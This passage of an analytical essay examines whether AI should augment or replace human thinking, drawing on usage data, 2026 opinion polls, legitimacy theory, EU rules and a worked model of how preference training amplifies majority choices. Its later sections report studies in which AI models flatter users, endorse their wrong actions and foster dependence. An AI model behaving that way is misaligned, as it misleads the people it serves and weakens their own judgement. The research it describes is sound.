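Neither company's categories match the difference between augmenting and replacing thought. For example, "doing" includes polishing a letter the user wrote, and "asking" includes asking which of two job offers to accept. The two companies' figures also can't be compared with each other. The only findings common to both are that people often delegate to AI and often collaborate with it, and that they delegate more at work.

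Firms describe their own use of AI as mostly augmentation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of firms used AI to augment tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs. But a firm can keep all its staff while AI does more of their thinking, so these figures are better evidence about whether AI replaces jobs than about whether it replaces thinking.

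### What usage data can reveal

Anthropic says its index shows whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". The data show whether people collaborated or delegated, but it is harder to establish which they preferred.

One reason is that the product people use affects how much they delegate. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when the products used the same model. Someone who moves from chat to Claude Code may therefore start delegating more without changing her opinion of AI.

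The mix of users and tasks also changes. Anthropic reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude website between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If students use Claude differently from other people, the share of augmentation will change with the school calendar. People who refuse to use AI don't appear in the data, so an increase in refusals would not show up as opposition.

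Even accurate records of individual choices would not show what people want for everyone. The parents' prices did not reveal that about half of them would rather no student used AI. Users' ratings of chatbot answers have the same weakness, because each records only what one person liked at one moment.

Usage data show which tasks people hand over to AI much better than surveys do, because people may misremember what they delegate or prefer not to admit it. The data are most informative when researchers can link them to the same people's stated views. When Anthropic linked the two in its survey, the users who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. This is evidence against the idea that heavy delegation is mostly reluctant, at least among people who chose Claude and agreed to answer questions about it.

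Heavy delegators were also as likely as other users to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because people were judging their own learning. When the survey asked what they hoped for in ten years, over half wanted people to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Their conversation logs could not show which tasks they considered tedious and which meaningful.

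## Do public attitudes limit which uses of AI are politically legitimate?

On most theories of legitimacy, a use of AI is not illegitimate just because it is unpopular. Public attitudes matter most when someone uses AI to exercise power over people who can't avoid it, as a parole board might, and least when a person uses it for her own work. In cases between these, public attitudes give people grounds to demand that officials and companies justify what they are doing and give people a say in the rules, but not a right to forbid the use. The theories apply to any country, but nearly all the polls are American.

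### What an unpopular use of AI lacks

Suppose a county replaces the officers who decide housing-benefit claims with software. The software is legal and makes fewer mistakes, but seven in ten residents object to it.

In Weber's descriptive sense, the county may have lost no legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber thought people accept an authority because it is long established, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust that it follows the law. He cared about belief in an authority's legitimacy because it makes a society more stable than self-interest or habit does. Residents can hold this belief about the county while disliking its software, just as people who hate a parking charge usually still think the county had the right to set it, and pay. A poll in which 70% dislike the software is therefore weak evidence that the county has lost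 legitimacy. It would be stronger evidence if residents doubted the county's right to decide claims this way, or if claimants stopped treating the decisions as binding.

Normative theories are about whether the county's power over claimants is justified. The table applies four of them to the software, along with the political theorist David Beetham's view, which falls between the two senses of legitimacy.

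| Theorist | When power is legitimate | Is the county's software legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| David Beetham | It can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs | No, if residents believe a person should answer for such decisions |
| John Locke | People have consented to the government, perhaps only tacitly | Yes, if living in the county counts as consent |
| John Rawls | It follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse | Yes, if claimants keep their constitutional rights |
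| Jean-Jacques Rousseau and later theorists of participation | Citizens take an equal part in the decision | No, if officials bought the software without involving residents |
| Joseph Raz | People do better by following it than by acting on their own judgement | Yes, if the software is more accurate and accuracy is all that matters |

Only Beetham's answer depends directly on what residents now believe. Theorists of participation look at how the county made the decision, so they would object to a system that officials imposed, even if it was popular, and accept an unpopular one that survived a fair vote.

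Rawls asks what reasonable citizens *could* endorse. Polls can't measure that, but they can reveal people's reasons for objecting. Rawls thought that on constitutional questions people should justify coercion with reasons that don't depend on any one religion or philosophy. "A claimant should be able to explain her case to someone" meets that requirement, but "machines offend God" doesn't. Some later philosophers, such as Gerald Gaus, require only that all reasonable people accept the same decision, each for their own reasons. This allows the religious reason, but the decision must also be acceptable to reasonable claimants who would rather have a quick answer from the software. When the public is divided, neither a rule imposing the software nor a rule forbidding it is likely to meet this standard.

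Raz's view is the most favourable to a machine that works well. A claimant has good reason to want the right amount of money, and if the software gets it right more often than she or an officer would, she does better by accepting its decision. But people have reason to work out some matters for themselves even if they do it less well, such as how to vote or what to believe. Raz allowed for this in a 2006 article by adding the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. That condition is probably met for a housing claim but not for a student's essay, since the point of the essay is for her to think it through.

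Many uses of AI involve no political power. The encyclopedia entry *Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as the standard for judging governance, from states to municipalities, because these bodies issue and enforce directives. A novelist who drafts with a chatbot issues no directives. A company that replaces its copywriters with AI has power over them, but whether that power is political is disputed. For uses like these, the question is whether the government may restrict them, and a restriction is an exercise of coercive power. A law against AI copywriting must be justified to people who want to use AI for copywriting, just as the county's software must be justified to claimants.

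### The case for letting attitudes count

The best argument that public attitudes limit which uses of AI are legitimate starts from AI's effects on people who never chose to use it. If most job applicants have AI write their cover letters, employers may stop reading them, and an applicant who writes well loses her chance to show it. If most pupils have AI write their essays, everyone, including people who avoid AI, will later live among voters, doctors and officials who had less practice at reasoning.

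It is also hard to opt out. A prisoner can't choose a different parole board, and many parents who would like schools to ban AI pay for it anyway because they fear their child will fall behind. Locke would say that people who stay and take part have tacitly consented. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. A student who uses a chatbot because everyone else in the class does is under much milder pressure, but this use is similarly poor evidence of consent.

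Finally, the public has little trust in the people making the decisions. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many also doubt the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 68% said AI companies were trying to encourage making tasks easier for people and 78% said replacing human workers, so at least 46% said both. Two-thirds doubt that the government will make sure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*).

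Together, these points suggest that anyone who replaces human thinking with AI for people who can't opt out owes those people a justification and a say in the decision. Trusted officials might reasonably ask for the benefit of the doubt while they try out a use of AI, but distrusted officials have a weaker case for asking.

The argument requires only that rules for AI be made through ordinary politics, not that the public vote on whether to allow it. Nobody held such a vote on cars or smartphones, though both changed life for people who didn't want them. But governments did use ordinary politics to make drivers pass tests and obey speed limits. Nor does the argument give a majority a veto over every use of AI it dislikes, because the first two points hardly apply to some uses. Someone who has a chatbot plan his holiday, for example, affects almost nobody else, and people who dislike the idea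 can plan their own.

### Oversight and bans in the 2026 polls

A large majority of Americans want the government to oversee AI, but far fewer want it to stop AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development, and 9% opposed them. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

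Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% said so in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In Quinnipiac University polling (2026), the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

In two polls, nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% held this view, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll four months earlier, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The partisan gap was much wider in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), than in the YouGov poll, where the figures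 were 71% and 66%.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the choices a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News found the same preference for slowing over stopping that month. But in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Nearly three-quarters of the same respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. Some people evidently support a pause when asked about it alone but prefer a slowdown when the poll offers one.

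Bans on particular uses are another matter, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | 86% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac) | 30% |
| Use no AI in decisions such as hiring, loans and parole (Rutgers) | 45–54% |
| Allow no student to use AI (Bursztyn and colleagues, parents of teenagers) | 44%, or 57% after a warning |
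| Ban a brain or body enhancement (Immordino and colleagues) | 6% |

Several of these proposals would have more support than a general halt, even though they are bans. People seem more willing to keep AI out of a particular place than to stop its development. The last row suggests that they are most reluctant to ban things people do to themselves, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

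The general questions also have little to do with thinking. A chatbot that writes students' essays could pass every safety test, remain under full human control, and still do the students' thinking for them. When people ask for guardrails, they may have in mind rogue systems, fraud or lost jobs, so a legislator can't infer from the 86% whether the public wants to limit AI that thinks for people. The surveys about parole and classrooms are much better evidence, but there are fewer of them.

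### Four objections

**People know too little.** Many people answer questions about AI without having thought about it much, and some change their answers within months. On this view, a government that followed such opinions would be acting on guesses. Pollsters can reduce this problem by informing people before asking them. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs respondents on AI, including how people have used it to spread misinformation, make fake videos and steal private data, before asking about policy. Legislators have good reason to give answers from such surveys more weight than answers people give without a briefing.

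Better-informed people don't necessarily want less regulation. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) told some survey participants how technology will affect routine, repetitive jobs and others how it will affect white-collar jobs that involve thinking, and compared both with a placebo group. They expected the information to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own kind of job was under threat. The average effect was modest, but the information about AI strongly increased support among people who knew more about technology.

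So people who know little about technology may be underestimating how much they have to gain from regulation. But Heinrich and Witko did not randomly assign knowledge, so the knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways, such as having more to lose. Their result also makes it harder to judge how much weight these opinions deserve. An accountant who wants rules because AI threatens her salary has an ordinary political interest, like a farmer who wants subsidies. Such interests count in a democracy, but they are a weaker reason for coercing other people than a concern that everyone could share.

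People can know little about a technology and still know what matters to them. A mother may not know how a language model works or how good next year's version will be, but she can still judge that her son should learn to build an argument. To decide whether he should use AI, though, she needs to know whether it is likely to stop him from learning that.

The evidence partly supports the worry that relying on AI weakens people's thinking. In the randomised experiments by Bastani and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, people who could get answers from an AI did worse later without it. A Stanford review that Education Week describes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) searched 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. In those, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped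 consistently. These studies measure how well people learn something new. Few studies have tested whether adults lose skills they already have, or whether AI weakens thinking in general over many years. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rule to stop pupils from handing over their schoolwork to AI than for a rule to protect the thinking of experienced lawyers.

**Other people want the technology.** A man with dyslexia may write far better letters with a chatbot, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to explain her eviction notice. A majority wrongs these people if it forbids such uses because it finds them distasteful. Some people seem to extend their own tastes to everyone. In a March poll, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis.

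The objection is strong against bans on personal use, but few people ask for those. It is weaker against limits on using AI to judge other people, where a right to a human decision can protect those who object without taking the software away from everyone else. In the county's case, claimants could choose between the software and an officer, although offering the choice would cost money and those who chose an officer might wait longer.

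A school can't always let pupils choose whether to use AI. Those who write their own essays may fall behind classmates who use it, so the class may need one rule for everybody, and any rule will disadvantage someone. A complete ban would hurt pupils who would have learned more with an AI tutor, which is a reason to forbid AI essay-writing but allow AI tutoring, if the school can enforce the difference.

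**Attitudes may change.** Friis and Riley found much more support for automation when people imagined better and cheaper AI. This is a reason not to write the attitudes of 2026 into laws that will still bind people in 2030.

One answer to the argument that people will come to accept a use of AI is that laws can be temporary. A legislature could ban AI parole decisions for five years and then debate the ban again. Another answer is that nobody knows which way attitudes will move. Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in less than a year. If expecting people to accept a use of AI could justify going ahead with it now, expecting them to turn against it could equally justify stopping it.

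It also matters why people come to accept a system. If the county's claimants approve of it because it has been patient and accurate, their approval is good evidence that it was worth having. Their approval is very little evidence of that if they accept the system only because the last officer has retired and nobody remembers how to decide a claim. Waiting can also do harm, since delaying a medical system may leave people untreated. The case for waiting is therefore stronger where mistakes are hard to undo, as when a profession stops training its juniors.

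**Competition can make it risky to follow public opinion.** President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report. If he is right, a country that honours public caution could end up poorer and less safe. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must first provide basic goods such as security and stability, and must also justify how it provides them. If caution about AI endangered a country's security, following public opinion could undermine the state's legitimacy instead of protecting it.

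The public has heard this argument, and most people don't seem to accept it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. However, neither poll described the downsides of caution. People who accept slower development might not accept it if it meant a large loss of income or a weaker army, and no poll has asked about such trade-offs.

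The objection that limiting AI would make a country lose a technological race may have force for the most powerful models, but it hardly applies to many of the uses that people want to limit. No country will lose that race because its parole boards have human members or its 12-year-olds write their own essays. Companies can similarly object that a firm that keeps its analysts will lose business to a domestic competitor that replaces them, but a rule that applies to both firms removes that disadvantage. Foreign firms are harder to include in such a rule, so the objection is most serious in industries that trade internationally.

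### Rules that require a human decision-maker

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the best-known rules meant to keep people in charge of important decisions. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, not relying on them too much, and overruling or stopping them.

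Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It is now due to apply to systems such as hiring tools from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*).

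Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still insist that a human review the decision, give their own view and contest the result.

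In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen this rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have been unconvinced too, because their first draft compromise left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 remains law until those negotiations end.

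Both rules fit one of the clearest findings, that people object to AI having power over someone without a person in charge. But about half of Americans want no AI at all in decisions such as hiring and parole, and neither rule requires that. The match is also only suggestive, because the evidence is American and the laws are European.

Neither rule does much to keep people thinking, since a bank employee could approve a hundred automated loan decisions a day, spending ten seconds on each. The EU's top court closed part of this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Article 14 would help more if companies tested whether their overseers catch the system's mistakes, for example by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation.

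### School restrictions

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI in September 2026. New York City banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

Of the policies considered here, limits on pupils' use of AI most closely match the worry about AI's effect on thinking. They protect people who are still learning to reason, the group that the causal evidence covers. They also apply to all pupils, so a child whose family keeps them off AI is at less of a disadvantage in class.

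But the bans cover more than the evidence supports. They prohibit a chatbot that quizzes a pupil on fractions as well as one that does her homework, although the first is augmentation and may help her learn. Most objections to AI in education are about pupils no longer thinking for themselves, and a rule against having AI do assignments would address that more precisely. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because a teacher can see that a pupil has opened a chatbot much more easily than what the pupil asked it. That may justify a ban for young children. The case is weaker for older students, who will use AI at home whatever the district decides, and New York has exempted its high schools.

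The districts' decisions have a strong claim to legitimacy if the test is who makes them. Voters in Los Angeles elect the school board, and New York's schools answer to an elected mayor, so parents who disagree can campaign to change the policy, a power they don't have over the design of a chatbot.

### Taxes and research funding

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that American tax policy pushes firms towards replacing workers. They estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose an analyst would do a job for $90,000 and software would do it for $100,000. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the analyst costs the firm $112,500 and the software costs $105,000, so the firm chooses the software even though the analyst would be cheaper without the taxes.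 The economists would narrow the gap by taxing labour less and capital more, and they also consider a tax on automation itself for cases where that isn't possible.

This proposal responds to the public's concern about jobs, which is among the strongest the public has, but it would not necessarily protect anyone's thinking. The tax affects how many people a firm employs, not how much they reason, so a firm that keeps an analyst because she is now cheaper to employ may still give her an AI that writes her reports. The tax would also do nothing for students, since schoolwork is not paid employment.

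In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson go further, proposing that governments fund research on AI that complements people's skills, for example by helping a nurse or an electrician take on harder work. This comes closer to what people say they want for most tasks, which is AI that does part of the work alongside them. But the economists' test is whether a technology makes workers more valuable to employers. A tool could pass that test by giving an electrician instructions for repairs she doesn't understand, so that she earns more but learns little. A government that wanted to fund AI that improves workers' own abilities would also have to check what they can do when the tool is switched off, as Bastani and colleagues did with their students.

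## Can AI that follows human preferences protect people's wish to think for themselves?

Besides laws and school rules, the design of AI can help protect people's thinking. Companies train chatbots on human preferences, so if people want to keep thinking for themselves, chatbots should help them do it. Whether they do depends on which preferences the company uses and when it collects them. Quick ratings alone will probably not capture this wish, because a person can like a finished answer today and regret the lost practice next year. Other methods can capture it, but they rely either on someone's guess about what a person would want on reflection or on people choosing the harder option when it matters.

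### Four kinds of preference an AI could follow

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things AI could be aligned with, including a person's instructions and her interests, and these can conflict within a single request. For example, a trainee in a city housing department might ask a chatbot for a memo on the new rental law because she needs it by five o'clock, but she also wants to become good at reading statutes.

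Many AI companies learn what people prefer partly by asking them to choose the better of two answers, or by recording when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A trainee who wants to learn will probably still give a finished memo a thumbs up at ten to five. Her rating would reflect her wish to learn only if getting the finished memo annoyed her at that moment. If a stranger rates the answer instead, the rating is even less likely to reflect that wish.

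An AI could also follow people's stated wishes. If the trainee types "help me work this out, but don't write it for me", the chatbot has a clear instruction. But most people don't explain their long-term hopes when they ask for a memo. The trainee may also say one thing on Monday and ask for the opposite on Friday.

Idealised wishes are what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The best-known proposal for following them is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act only where those wishes agree. In his example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Most of us would give him box B. The trainee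 may be making a similar mistake if she believes that reading a finished memo will teach her as much as writing one. An AI that followed her idealised wishes could protect her wish to learn even if she never mentioned it, but it would have to guess what she would want, and nobody could easily check the guess.

Finally, an AI could follow principles gathered from the public through surveys or citizens' assemblies. One principle might be that AI should coach people who are learning a skill. If the organisers ask about it, this method can pick up what people want for everyone, which no individual rating captures. But someone still has to decide whether a trainee with a deadline counts as a learner. Gabriel favours a version of this approach, arguing that the aim should be fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse.

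### How a 65% preference becomes a 99.8% habit

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training chatbots on ratings. A company first trains a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Companies now use other methods too, including training on text generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

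Imagine that raters compare a finished answer with a guided one, which gives hints and leaves the person to finish the work. They prefer the finished answer 65% of the time. The standard formula for turning such comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P = e^F / (e^F + e^G)

P is the share of comparisons that the finished answer wins, here 0.65. F and G are the scores of the finished and guided answers, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

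F − G = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of zero would mean that raters were evenly split.

The company then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from how it behaved before. In the simplest version, training maximises

average score − β × D

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's new mix of answers has moved from the old one. β (beta) is the penalty weight, which sets how much that movement costs. The best mix under this rule has

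odds after training = odds before training × e^((F − G) / β)

where the odds are the number of finished answers for every guided one. If the chatbot starts with an even split, the odds before training are 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 6.2 and the odds after training are about 488 to 1. The chatbot gives the finished answer 99.8% of the time.

| Penalty weight (β) | Finished answers after training |
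|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Only a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the split among the raters. With lower weights, the chatbot almost always gives the kind of answer that a moderate majority prefers. Starting from a different mix of answers hardly helps. With a weight of 0.1, a chatbot that gave guided answers nine times out of ten before training would still end up giving finished answers 98% of the time.

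Guided answers won 35% of the comparisons, but the chatbot now gives one only about once in every 490 replies. The formula also treats disagreement and indecision the same way. The gap is 0.62 whether every rater picks the finished answer 65% of the time or 65 raters out of 100 always pick it and 35 never do. The formula doesn't account for how much people care, either. Suppose the 65 would each gain one point of benefit from a finished answer, and the 35 would each gain five from a guided one. Guided answers would do more good overall, by 175 points to 65, but the comparisons would look the same.

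The formula also leaves out long-run preferences, because P contains only what raters chose on the day. Perhaps 60% of the same raters would say a month later, after an exam, that the guided answer would have been better for them.

Real training is messier, because a chatbot has thousands of possible answers to choose from and companies usually stop before reaching the mathematical optimum. A preference model also scores each answer together with the request. If a user writes that she is studying for an exam, raters may prefer the guided answer 80% of the time. The gap is then about −1.39, and the chatbot will guide her almost every time. Training therefore preserves people's wish to think for themselves when they express it, but not when they ask for help in the same words as everyone else, as the trainee does.

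### What people give a thumbs up

The 65% figure is invented, but two studies suggest that real ratings sometimes favour AI that takes over people's thinking. Neither study compares finished answers with guided ones.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the Claude website from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Claude models classified the conversations. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step on a four-step scale.

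Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, got complete messages with advice on when to send them, sent them as written and came back for the next one.

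The researchers also examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when the conversation showed that users had actually acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of them had expressed regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". So ratings can reflect this kind of harm if users notice it before they rate the conversation, but not if they notice it a week later or never.

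Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. They also rate the whole conversation, so nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the thinking to them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust human wish to defer. Their measure is of disempowerment, which differs from replaced thinking. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but they don't count her as disempowered, since she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. People who object to AI replacing thought might count some losses that this measure leaves out.

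The researchers then tested whether training would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to pick the best answers. Picking more selectively barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is more encouraging than the thumbs-up data, because it suggests that a preference model trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness needn't push people towards dependence. But because the share didn't fall much either, this training signal offered users' independence little protection.

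Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery by AI, which can spare people from reconsidering. They tested 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

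They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering chatbot, instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, or a critical one, instructed to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering chatbot came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, and people described the critical one that way about as often.

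Cheng and colleagues conclude that training models on immediate user satisfaction has probably already made them more flattering, and that companies have little reason to stop this because flattery brings users back. But the experiments compared praise with criticism, and a chatbot that always calls its users unreasonable is not much better at helping them think. A fairer comparison would include a chatbot that asks how the other person in a quarrel might see it, and people might prefer that chatbot.

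### Preferences that the AI helped to form

An AI that does people's thinking may also change the preferences it later follows. Suppose that after a year of finished answers people are out of practice, so guided answers feel like harder work. The share who prefer finished answers rises from 65% to 75%, and the gap in scores from 0.62 to 1.10. The company takes the new ratings as confirmation that it was right. The loss of skill is realistic, since high-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chat window did worse once they lost it. That result doesn't show whether people who lose practice also stop wanting it.

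Over time, the ratings may also come to reflect the choices people are offered. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that people who create technologies "shape the option sets available to individual people". In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point to a long-standing concern that technology can lock in certain values and relationships of authority. If every word processor opened with a finished draft, a child could grow up without ever facing a blank page. Her lack of interest in blank pages would be a poor reason for the design, since the design may have caused it.

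The philosopher Jon Elster described this kind of preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases where people come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the same process that limits their choices also shaped those wants. A graduate who joins a firm where AI writes every memo may say that she never cared about reading statutes, and an AI that follows her preferences will accept this.

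Not every change of this kind is sour grapes. Elster distinguished sour grapes, which he called adaptation, from deliberately training oneself to want something else and from learning through experience. An analyst who has written memos for ten years, tries AI and finds that she doesn't miss the work has probably learned something about herself. One sign of adaptation is that the old preference comes back when the option returns. Researchers could look for this by giving people who prefer finished answers a few months of good guided help and then letting them choose freely. If most kept choosing guided help, their earlier preference for finished answers would look like adaptation.

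But a few months of guided help also shapes what people want, so the experiment has no neutral starting point. John Stuart Mill faced a similar problem in comparing pleasures, and he trusted the judgment of people who had experienced both. For writing and reasoning, the people who have worked both with and without AI are mostly adults who learned before chatbots existed. If Mill's method is right, developers should ask them soon which they prefer, because every year fewer people starting work will have that experience.

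Conversation data provide only weak evidence that users are changing. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, even among conversations about the same areas of life. The researchers could not tell whether people had grown more comfortable deferring to AI, newer models behaved differently, or different people had started leaving ratings.

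*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable. The paper also argues that preferences leave out too much to stand in for human values. For example, "she chose the finished memo" doesn't tell us why she chose it or whether she thinks that reason is a good one.

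### Asking people later, or asking the public

One remedy is to collect ratings later, when people know how things turned out. In the earlier example, 60% of raters would say a month later that the guided answer had been better. If the company trained on those later ratings, the gap would become ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the chatbot would give guided answers 98% of the time. The majority's long-run preference would then count, but the chatbot would still neglect the minority, because the 40% who wanted finished answers would hardly ever get one.

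Late ratings also depend on people judging their own abilities correctly. If, as Maier argues, AI users tend to misjudge them, the trainee may be just as pleased with her memo a month later. A company would have to test her without the AI to find out whether she had learned anything, and then ask her which kind of help she would rather have had. That would be slow and expensive, and few users would agree to it, but a few thousand volunteers might be enough to correct everyone else's ratings.

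Asking the public what rules an AI should follow shows what people want for everyone, unlike ratings or the prices that parents named for a chatbot subscription. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that most technical work on alignment focuses on one person using one AI, and that society as a whole needs attention too.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behaviour it wants. People largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. A company can therefore consult the public about an AI's rules, but OpenAI decided for itself which disagreements to act on. Broad agreement with the Spec is also weak evidence of what people think about a subject they may not have considered, such as whether a chatbot should sometimes hold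 back an answer it could give. A consultation on that would have to brief people first.

### Writing autonomy into the rules

The two best-known sets of published rules both try to protect people's independence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

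This wish is idealised and applied to one user at a time. The constitution gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. A student who mentions her exam should therefore get help that teaches her. The trainee, who mentions only her deadline, will probably get her finished memo, unless Claude infers from "trainee" that she wants to learn.

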